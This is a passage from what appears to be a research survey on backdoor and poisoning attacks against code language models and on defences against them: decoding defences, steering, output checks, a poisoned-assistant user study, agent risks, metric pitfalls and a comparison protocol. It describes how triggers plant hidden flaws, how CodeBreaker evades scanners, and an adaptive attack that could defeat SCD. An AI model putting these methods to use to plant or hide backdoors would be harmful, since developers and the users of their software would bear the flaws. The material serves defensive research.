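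A small language model first extracts the functional requirements. For each new token, the code generator then calculates two sets of raw scores, called logits. One set, $\ell_{\text{full}}$, uses the whole request, and the other, $\ell_{\text{key}}$, uses only the extracted requirements. SCD measures the difference between them over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and blends them:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i} - \ell_{\text{key},i})^2}, \qquad \ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}})$$

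The generator follows the full request when the two sets nearly agree and relies on the extracted requirements when they differ a lot. With the default $\beta = 1.5$ and a difference of $D = 2$, only 5% of the full request's extra influence remains.

The researchers backdoored three seven-billion-parameter models at a poisoning rate of 5%. The triggers were a rare word, an innocent-looking sentence and the word "security". The planted flaw was a hidden register that copies the chip's input. The table gives averages over the models and triggers on VerilogEval, a set of 156 design tasks.

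| Defence | ASR | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.2% | 41.2% |
| Translate the request into Chinese and back | 68.6% | 42.5% |
| ONION, removing five tokens | 60.3% | 35.3% |
| Paraphrase the request with GPT-5 | 23.9% | 40.0% |
| SCD | 2.2% | 43.8% |

Paraphrasing often failed against the trigger word "security" because GPT-5 replaced it with a synonym that still activated the backdoor. SCD also worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with an attack success rate of 4.3%.

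On ResBench, a second benchmark, the paper's main results give an average ASR of 1.39%, but its table for the default setting gives about 2.6%. The difference comes from CodeLlama, whose main results match those for a stronger setting, $\beta = 2.5$. SCD's apparent improvement in tasks solved is also doubtful. CodeLlama's percentages on VerilogEval fit totals of 132 or 84 tasks, not 156, so its rise from 35% to 44% may come from a different selection of tasks. The other two models solved about as many tasks as before.

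The paper's theorem limits what an attacker can achieve only if the trigger shifts every token's logit by the same amount, $\Delta$. In that case $D$ equals $\Delta$, and the shift that survives is $\Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which never exceeds $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25. But if the trigger raises a single token's logit by 10, in a vocabulary of 32,000, then $D$ is $10/\sqrt{32{,}000}$, or about 0.056, and 92% of the shift survives. The backdoors in the experiments evidently changed the logits more broadly. An attacker who trained a backdoor to change only a few logits might defeat the defence, so researchers should try that adaptive attack first.

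An attacker could also hide the trigger in a functional requirement, such as special handling for one unusual input value. The researchers discuss this but don't test it. They also tried an extreme defense that ignores the written request and uses only the names of the chip's inputs and outputs. This reduced the ASR to zero, but the model solved only 17% of the tasks.

SCD runs the code generator twice for each token. With optimised software, generating 512 tokens took about 1.5 seconds on one graphics card, and extracting the requirements took up to 0.2 seconds more. The defender also needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, which many commercial services don't provide.

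Applying SCD to ordinary software would require a different extractor. In a completion tool, the "request" is the surrounding code, and a trigger could be an import statement that the program needs. Words such as "secure" may also be real requirements, so discarding that word when a developer asks for a secure login page could make the result worse.

### Steering towards secure code

SVEN, which He and Vechev published in 2023, steers a code generator without changing its weights. They trained two short sequences of vectors, called prefixes, on pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and the other towards insecure code. Training concentrates on the tokens that the fix changed and penalises departures from the original model elsewhere, so that the model still writes working programs.

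The secure prefix raised the share of secure programs written by the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model from 59.1% to 92.3%. The insecure prefix lowered the share from 59.1% to 36.8%, so an attacker could use the same technique to make a model write less secure code.

SVEN was designed to counter a model's general tendency to write insecure code, not to defend against backdoors. Its secure prefix may not override a trigger that makes one particular insecure line much more likely, and its training pairs cover only some types of vulnerability. The user also needs access to the model's internals. A simple experiment would be to add the secure prefix to a backdoored CodeGen and measure the attack success rate with and without the trigger.

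### Checking the output

A major advantage of checking the finished code is that it can catch flaws whether they came from an attacker, a natural trigger or an ordinary mistake. It also works with any model.

Static analysers search code for known patterns without running it. They can catch the cruder poisoning attacks, which teach the model to write a recognisable insecure call. But *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* describes CodeBreaker, an attack that rewrites the flaw so that both static analysers, such as Semgrep and CodeQL, and detectors based on language models miss it. Filtering the training data with the same analysers would miss those poisoned examples too.

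Tests run the code, so a test that triggers a flaw can reveal it however the flaw is written. The student search at the start of this section passes a test with "History" whichever line the model writes, but the first line fails with "Women's Studies" because the apostrophe ends the text early. Developers could generate awkward inputs like this automatically, a technique called fuzzing.

Tests can't detect a flaw that never affects the results they check. The hidden register in the Verilog experiments passes every test because the chip's output stays the same. A proof of correctness would also miss the register if the specification covers only the output. A reviewer would have to ask why the register is there, and a tool could help by listing any stored data or network connection that isn't needed for what the user requested.

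### Developers working with a poisoned assistant

If automatic checks miss a flaw, the developer may still notice it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 professional developers. Ten used a tool that completes code as the user types, ten used a tool that writes code from a description, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a poisoned version of CodeGen, but the developers didn't know about the poisoning.

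The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up an internet address. The table shows the share of solutions with each flaw and, in brackets, the share in which the developer had accepted the poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure encryption key | 44% | 80% (40%) | 100% (90%) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% (30%) | 80% (80%) |
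| SQL injection | 90% | 80% (30%) | 90% (90%) |
| Command injection | 20% | 50% (30%) | 70% (70%) |

Developers with the generation tool mostly checked whether the code worked and then submitted it. Those with the completion tool often began by searching the web, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in a complete example. One of them had chosen a secure encryption mode, but while he was fixing an unrelated error, the tool suggested a weak one and he switched to it.

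Expertise didn't help much. None of the eight security specialists given a poisoned tool used a secure key. The one who filtered the input to prevent command injection blocked only two characters, and the published code still lets through a semicolon, which separates commands on Linux. Oh and colleagues counted that solution as secure, so the true figure for command injection with the generation tool is probably 80%.

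Nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same SQL mistake, which shows why a control group matters. But the study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effects of the poison from those of using an assistant. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an ordinary assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure.

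The groups were also small. For command injection, a difference between seven out of ten and two out of ten has a p-value of about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test. The participants worked under time pressure on code that nobody would use, which may have made them less careful than usual. A useful follow-up would repeat the study with a current assistant, an unpoisoned control group and the automatic checks that companies normally run.

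### Coding agents

A completion tool mainly reads the code around the cursor. A coding agent also searches the repository, reads bug reports and documentation, installs other people's packages, runs commands and reads their output. An attacker who can write to any of these sources can show the model a backdoor trigger without access to the developer's request. Even if the model has no backdoor, the attacker can plant misleading code or text that instructs the agent to do something harmful (prompt injection).

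An agent can also cause harm sooner, because it may run a harmful command immediately, while an insecure line of code has to get through review and reach users before anyone can exploit it. Souly and colleagues suggest future work on backdoors that make agents act maliciously in particular contexts.

The defences described above would be harder to apply to agents. SCD would have to identify which parts of an entire repository are functional requirements. CodeScan tests short pieces of code, so its prompts would have to cover long sessions in which the flaw might be a shell command. Checks on output are easier to adapt because software can inspect each command before it runs. For instance, blocking network access stops an agent from sending out a password, regardless of what triggered the attempt.

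Measurements from 2026 cover only parts of the problem. Ghitu and Wicker certify an agent's choice among 150 tools, but their certificate applies to a fixed list, not to free text such as a shell command. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* tested agents on rewritten code and measured a weakness, but did not measure a defence against it.

In a fuller test, researchers could give a backdoored agent ordinary programming tasks and place the trigger in the request, a source file or a package's documentation. They could then record how often the agent writes the flaw or runs the harmful command, how often each check prevents this, and how many tasks the agent still completes.

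## Testing defences fairly, alone and in combination

Papers count successful attacks differently, so two papers could report different results for the same perfect repair of the same model. One could report that the repair cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 45%, and the other that it cut ASR from 50% to 35%, which would make the defence look weaker in the second paper.

### Five ways to count the same predictions

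*A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) points out two incompatible definitions of attack success rate (ASR). A study of how inputs activate a network's neurons defines ASR as one minus the accuracy on altered inputs, so any wrong answer counts as a success. The paper that introduced AFRAIDOOR counts only the answer the attacker wanted.

Take 20 test functions, half of them defective, and a backdoor whose target label is "non-defective":

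| Functions | True label | Clean model | Backdoored model, trigger added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Defective | Defective | Non-defective |
| 1 | Defective | Defective | Defective |
| 3 | Defective | Non-defective | Non-defective |
| 3 | Non-defective | Defective | Non-defective |
| 1 | Non-defective | Defective | Defective |
| 6 | Non-defective | Non-defective | Non-defective |

Now suppose a defence repairs the model perfectly, so that it gives the clean model's answers whether or not the trigger is present. The ASR before and after the repair depends on the definition:

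| What counts as a success | Out of | Backdoored | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any wrong label | All 20 functions | 50% | 35% |
| The target label | All 20 functions | 90% | 45% |
| The target label | The 10 defective functions | 90% | 30% |
| The target label, where the clean model gave the other one | All 20 functions | 45% | 0% |
| The target label, where the clean model gave the other one | The 11 functions the clean model calls defective | 82% | 0% |

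Sun and colleagues count only defective functions when they test EliBadCode, as in the third row. The fourth row is the formula in Chen and colleagues' review. Under the third definition, a perfect repair leaves an ASR of 30%, and a reader who doesn't know the clean model's error rate can't tell this from a partly failed repair. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) restricts ASR to eligible inputs and also reports the clean model's ASR. Several of the near-zero results described earlier would have been open to question if they had been reported with this baseline.

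*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) shows that an attack's success rate without a detector is also a poor predictor of its success rate with one. Hussain and colleagues therefore list a second measure, the share of all triggered inputs that both get past the detector and produce the attacker's output. A detector that blocks every input gets a perfect score of zero, so this measure is meaningful only alongside accuracy under the same defence, which Mu and colleagues report for CodePurify.

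"DSR" also has two meanings. For spectral signatures it stands for "detection success rate", which Hussain and colleagues calculate by dividing the number of poisoned examples removed by the total removed. If a dataset has 200 poisoned examples and the defender removes the usual 300, even a perfect detector scores only 67%, although its recall is 100%. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* also uses DSR for "defense success rate", the share of triggered inputs on which ONION prevents the attacker's output by deleting $k$ words. For random dead code in a summarisation task, this share rose from 3% with one word deleted to over 95% with five. The measure does not penalise deleting legitimate code, so deleting the entire function would presumably score close to 100%.

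### Poisoning rates and borrowed datasets

The poisoning rate changes how strong the attack is. In *Double Backdoored* (2024), a study of models that write code from instructions, the ASR was 76% to 86% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and nearly 100% at 3%. A higher rate also makes poisoned examples easier for filters to find but harder for certificates to cover.

A poisoning rate alone also doesn't show how many examples were poisoned. At 1%, an attacker plants 210 functions in Devign but about 4,500 in the summarisation dataset of 454,451 functions. The number may matter more than the rate, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, so papers should give both.

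Most studies reuse a few datasets. By Chen and colleagues' tally, 12 studies of attacks or defences used CodeSearchNet and nine used BigCloneBench. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but every study then inherits the same flaws. (It can even be unclear which dataset a paper means. Chen and colleagues' own table lists Devign as a Java dataset and links to Defects4J, a different collection, though their text correctly describes it as C.)

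Devign's labels come from security researchers' decisions about whether each commit fixed a vulnerability, and the dataset marks functions from before such a fix as vulnerable. But a commit that fixes one function may also change another that had no vulnerability. Suppose 20% of the functions labelled "defective" have no defect. A perfect detector would call them non-defective, and an evaluation that counts only functions labelled "defective" would record each one as a successful attack. The ASR could then never fall below 20% unless the defence made the detector worse.

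A more basic problem is that the detectors may not be detecting defects. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) introduced a dataset of 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and the other half the same functions after a patch. It tested six of the best models trained on standard data, and on average they did worse than random guessing at telling the vulnerable functions from the patched ones.

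If a detector labels both the vulnerable and non-vulnerable versions of a function defective, its correct answer on the vulnerable one is partly luck, and protecting that answer from an attacker has little value. An evaluation could count attacks only on functions where the undefended model labels both versions correctly. Few functions would qualify with current detectors, which is useful to know.

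### Tuning a defence on the test attack

Sun and colleagues tried several search lengths for EliBadCode and chose 100 rounds because the search then found the trigger in all 27 scenarios, whereas with 50 rounds it missed the trigger in some scenarios with CodeT5. The main results come from the same 27 scenarios. This doesn't make them wrong, but in practice a defender has one suspicious model and no known trigger to tune on. The best settings for spectral signatures are likewise known only in hindsight.

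Risse and Böhme tested whether training on transformed code helps a model handle transformations it wasn't trained on. For each of 11 semantics-preserving transformations, they trained a model on code rewritten with it, then tested the model on code rewritten with the same transformation and with each of the other ten. Training restored 69.0% of the lost performance on one dataset and 66.2% on the other when the transformations matched, but performance dropped by a further 30.2% and 77.5% (apparently as a share of the original loss) when they didn't.

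The result counts against adversarial training, because an attacker has no reason to use the transformation the defender trained on. SPACE did transfer to some unseen edits in the experiments described earlier, so the failure may not be universal. Researchers can easily repeat the test by dividing attacks into families, such as renaming, inserted code and restructured loops, then tuning the defence on some families and reporting results on the rest.

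### Attackers who know the defence

The designer of an adaptive attack knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. Real attackers can read published papers, so a defence tested only on older attacks has passed an easier test than the one it will face in use. Earlier sections describe the five defences in the table.

| Defence | Was it tested against an attacker who knows about it? |
| --- | --- |
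| KillBadCode | Yes, with predictable-looking triggers and with a very common token |
| EliBadCode | Yes, but only with longer triggers |
| DeCE | No, only discussed |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | No, a trigger inside a functional requirement was only discussed |
| EP-Shield | No |

Two of the five defences had such a test, and one of the tests was narrow. We can't estimate a rate for the whole field from five hand-picked examples, but the pattern isn't encouraging.

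EliBadCode's test is narrow because the defence looks for a label that is unusually easy to reach, and a longer trigger does little to change that. Sun and colleagues argue that programmers would notice very long names, which is fair but doesn't cover attackers who don't use them. A serious adaptive test targets the quantity the defence measures. It also runs the attack against the undefended model to check that it works, because otherwise a low ASR may only mean that the attack was weak.

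Papers should report a defence's worst result as well as its average, since an attacker can choose which attack to use. Ghannoum and Ghafari's detector, for example, did well on three unseen attacks but badly on a fourth.

### Does the attacked program still do the same thing?

An attack on a defect detector counts only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found 94 supposedly semantics-preserving transformations in 28 publications. They implemented 39 of them from four publications and checked by hand up to 20 functions rewritten by each transformation. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what the code did.

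It is easy to mistake an edit that changes a program's behaviour for one that preserves it. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) lists swapping `i++` and `++i` among the trivial transformations. On a line of its own, either one adds 1 to `i`. But `buf[i++] = c` writes to position `i`, while `buf[++i] = c` writes to the next position, which may lie outside the buffer. If it does, the swap has introduced a defect, and a change in the detector's prediction would be correct.

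Yefet and colleagues restricted their attacks to renaming and dead code because these changes, unlike reordering statements, need no analysis of the program. Even renaming can go wrong. If a Python function already has a variable `count`, renaming `total` to `count` merges the two variables, and the program may still run.

The easiest check is to compile the edited program. Chen and colleagues describe a "valid rate", the share of edited programs that compile, and a combined score that multiplies this rate by the average drop in the model's output quality. The combined score can mislead because the average includes programs that don't compile. Suppose half the edited programs compile, and quality drops by 10% on those and by 70% on the broken ones. The average drop is 40%, so the score is 20%, but it would be only 5% if the average covered just the valid programs. It would be better to discard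 broken programs before measuring the drop in quality.

Running tests catches more of the edits that change a program's behaviour. If an edit changes the result on a share $q$ of possible inputs, $n$ random tests all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. Problems in APPS, a dataset of programming exercises, have about 21 tests each, so an edit that changes the result on 1% of inputs would pass them all 81% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability takes 299 tests. Functions in Devign come without tests, and many won't compile outside their project.

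For defective code, ordinary tests can miss the most important change, the removal of the defect. If an edit to `copy_name` accidentally removed the overflow, every test with a short string would still pass. The tests need at least one input that triggers the defect, such as a string longer than `len`, and a tool that reports memory errors.

Equivalence checking tries to prove that two programs behave identically. No method can do this for all programs, but many attacks need only a simple proof:

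- For renaming, replace all names in both versions with numbered placeholders and check that the results match.
- For inserted code, delete the insertion, check that the original comes back, and prove separately that the inserted lines have no effect.
- For restructured code, compile both versions without debugging information. Identical machine code means identical behaviour, though different machine code proves nothing. A verifier can then check the remaining cases up to a fixed number of loop passes.

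### Why similarity scores measure stealth poorly

Many papers use CodeBLEU to show that an attack is hard to notice. The score was designed for grading generated code against a reference answer:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weighted}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{syntax}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{data flow}}$$

The first two terms compare sequences of tokens, and the other two compare the syntax tree and how values pass between variables. Renaming mostly affects the first two, which depend on how many tokens changed, not on how odd the new ones look.

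In `copy_name`, changing `len` to `len_qv` alters 2 of the 33 tokens, while changing `src`, `len` and `buf` to `source`, `size` and `copy` alters 7. The strange suffix therefore scores as the stealthier edit in a token comparison, although a reviewer would be far more likely to question it. Chen and colleagues also note that, in general, people can miss edits that score as large and notice edits that score as small.

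Researchers have judged the stealth of different attacks in different ways. The evidence for BadCode comes from human reviewers and the evidence for AFRAIDOOR from automatic detectors, so these results don't show which is harder to notice. A fairer test would give reviewers the same mix of attacked and clean code for every attack and record how often they flag each. Most of the code should be clean, because reviewers who expect frequent attacks will look harder than they do at work.

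### What automated transformation can add

Metamorphic testing checks a program without needing the correct outputs. A tester changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, and counts a failure if the output changes. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 papers that test code models this way, using 121 transformations in total. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the papers and dead code in 64.5%, but changes to library calls in only 6%. The most common procedure was to apply a fixed set of edits once, without using the model's answers to choose better ones. This measures how a model copes with ordinary variation in code, but not how it copes with an attacker who keeps searching for edits that work.

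Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, use a language model to invent new transformations:

1. The language model reads a few Python programs and proposes a transformation unlike those already on its list.
2. It writes several programs that carry out the transformation. Auto-SPT keeps the one that best combines passing the unit tests with misleading a clone detector.
3. A search combines transformations, keeps the results that mislead the detector most, and discards any that fail the tests.

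Each of Auto-SPT's 20 new transformations worked on between 11 and 840 of 1,000 sample programs. The clone detector, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, gives each pair of programs a distance from 0 (clones) to 1 (unrelated). The average distance between a program and its rewritten version was 0.947 with Auto-SPT and 0.243 with earlier transformations. On EmbeddingGemma, a newer model, the distance with Auto-SPT was above 0.8.

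The rewritten programs are probably not stealthy, since a reviewer would surely question code produced by a transformation such as "Temporal State Inversion with Deferred Execution Queue". The equivalence check relies on unit tests, so some programs may behave differently from the originals on untested inputs. The approach seems most useful for producing transformations that a defence's developers have never seen, which would solve much of the tuning problem. Hooda and colleagues found that training on the rewritten code made clone detectors more robust.

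### Combining defences

If two detectors each miss 10% of poisoned examples, how many do they miss together? If their errors are independent, the answer is 1%. If they have the same blind spot, it is still 10%. In general, with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two defences each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the fraction of attacks that both miss is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises this combined miss rate to 3.7%, from 1% when the misses are independent.

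False positives add up as well. Suppose both detectors also flag 10% of clean examples:

| Rule | Poisoned examples missed | Clean examples flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use one detector | 10% | 10% |
| Flag if either does, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Flag if either does, identical errors | 10% | 10% |
| Flag only if both do, independent errors | 19% | 1% |

In the earlier dataset of 100,000 examples with 1,000 poisoned, adding an independent second detector under the "either" rule would catch 90 more poisoned examples and flag 8,910 more clean ones. The "both" rule suits a team that reviews flagged examples by hand, but it lets 190 poisoned examples through.

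Existing detectors probably have correlated errors. Spectral signatures, activation clustering, BadActs and DAN all look for unusual internal activations, and all did badly on style triggers. KillBadCode uses predictability instead, so it should complement them better, though it also relies on the attacker inserting something unusual. A test that counts how often particular features and labels occur together would use a third kind of evidence. An attacker who knows which detectors are combined will look for an attack that they all miss, so errors that look independent on fixed attacks may become correlated.

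Few studies have measured how well defences work in combination. Sun and colleagues combined EliBadCode with ONION and with AttDef, two filters that remove suspicious tokens. In each combination, the filter removes any input token whose vector is very similar to part of the trigger that EliBadCode recovered. This lowered the ASR to 0% on two attacks, without any unlearning. They don't report its effect on accuracy on clean code, which could fall if the trigger is an ordinary token such as `rb`. The filter also can't act as a backup if the trigger search fails, because it then has nothing to compare tokens against.

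Hort and colleagues instead rewrote each Devign function with the 16 transformations that had passed their manual check and combined a defect detector's predictions in three ways. None improved accuracy for either of the two detectors they used. *Securing Code Understanding* tested five defences against the same natural triggers, but only one at a time.

Defences can also interfere with each other. If a team renames all identifiers before running KillBadCode, the renaming removes the trigger token that KillBadCode would detect but leaves the false labels in the data. Running KillBadCode first avoids this. DeCE would similarly suppress some of what adversarial training is meant to teach.

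The running time of a combined defence depends on how its parts are arranged. Based on published times, which come from different hardware, running KillBadCode on the data and EliBadCode on the model would take 30 to 90 minutes in total. At inference, CodePurify followed by ENBECOME would take two to three seconds per function. If CodePurify instead had to clean each of ENBECOME's 100 copies, it would take 20 to 80 seconds.

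### A protocol for comparing defences

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a general benchmark for backdoor research, separates attacks from defences in its software, so that every defence can receive the same poisoned data. Code models need something similar. For a defect detector the size of CodeBERT, a reasonable protocol would be:

1. **State the threat model.** Say what the attacker can change, how many examples they can plant and what they know. Say also what the defender has, such as weights, confidence scores or trusted clean functions.
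2. **Share the attacks.** Publish fixed poisoned datasets with an inserted line, a renaming trigger and a style trigger, at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Train three models on each with different random seeds, which makes 27 backdoored models. Add a renaming attack and an attack on program structure for defences against adversarial examples, and keep at least one family of attacks out of all tuning.
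3. **Check validity.** Discard attacked programs that don't compile or that fail a test, and report how many there were.
4. **Run an adaptive attack.** Target the quantity that the defence measures, confirm that the attack works on the undefended model, and report the worst result.
5. **Publish the raw predictions.** Readers can then compute whichever ASR they prefer. Include an unpoisoned model, and add the trigger to non-defective functions too, to find repairs that have merely reversed the trigger's meaning. BackdoorBench's "robust accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that get their original label, doesn't reveal this when there are only two labels and every test function is defective, because it then equals one minus the ASR.
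6. **Measure false positives at realistic rates.** Test data filters on datasets with 1%, 0.1% and no poison. Test model scanners on at least 59 clean models, since that many without a false alarm are needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Sun and colleagues used six.
7. **Report clean accuracy with its uncertainty**, on ordinary test data and on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions.
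8. **Report compute**, with one-off costs separate from the cost per input, and include the number of queries to the model.
9. **Take combinations apart.** Test each defence alone, all of them together, and the set with each one removed in turn. List which attacks each defence missed, so that readers can see how far the blind spots overlap.

Training the backdoored and clean models takes 86 fine-tuning runs, which is a lot for one paper. But if a group published the models, others could reuse them to test a repair or a scanner, and would need to train new ones only for the adaptive attack.
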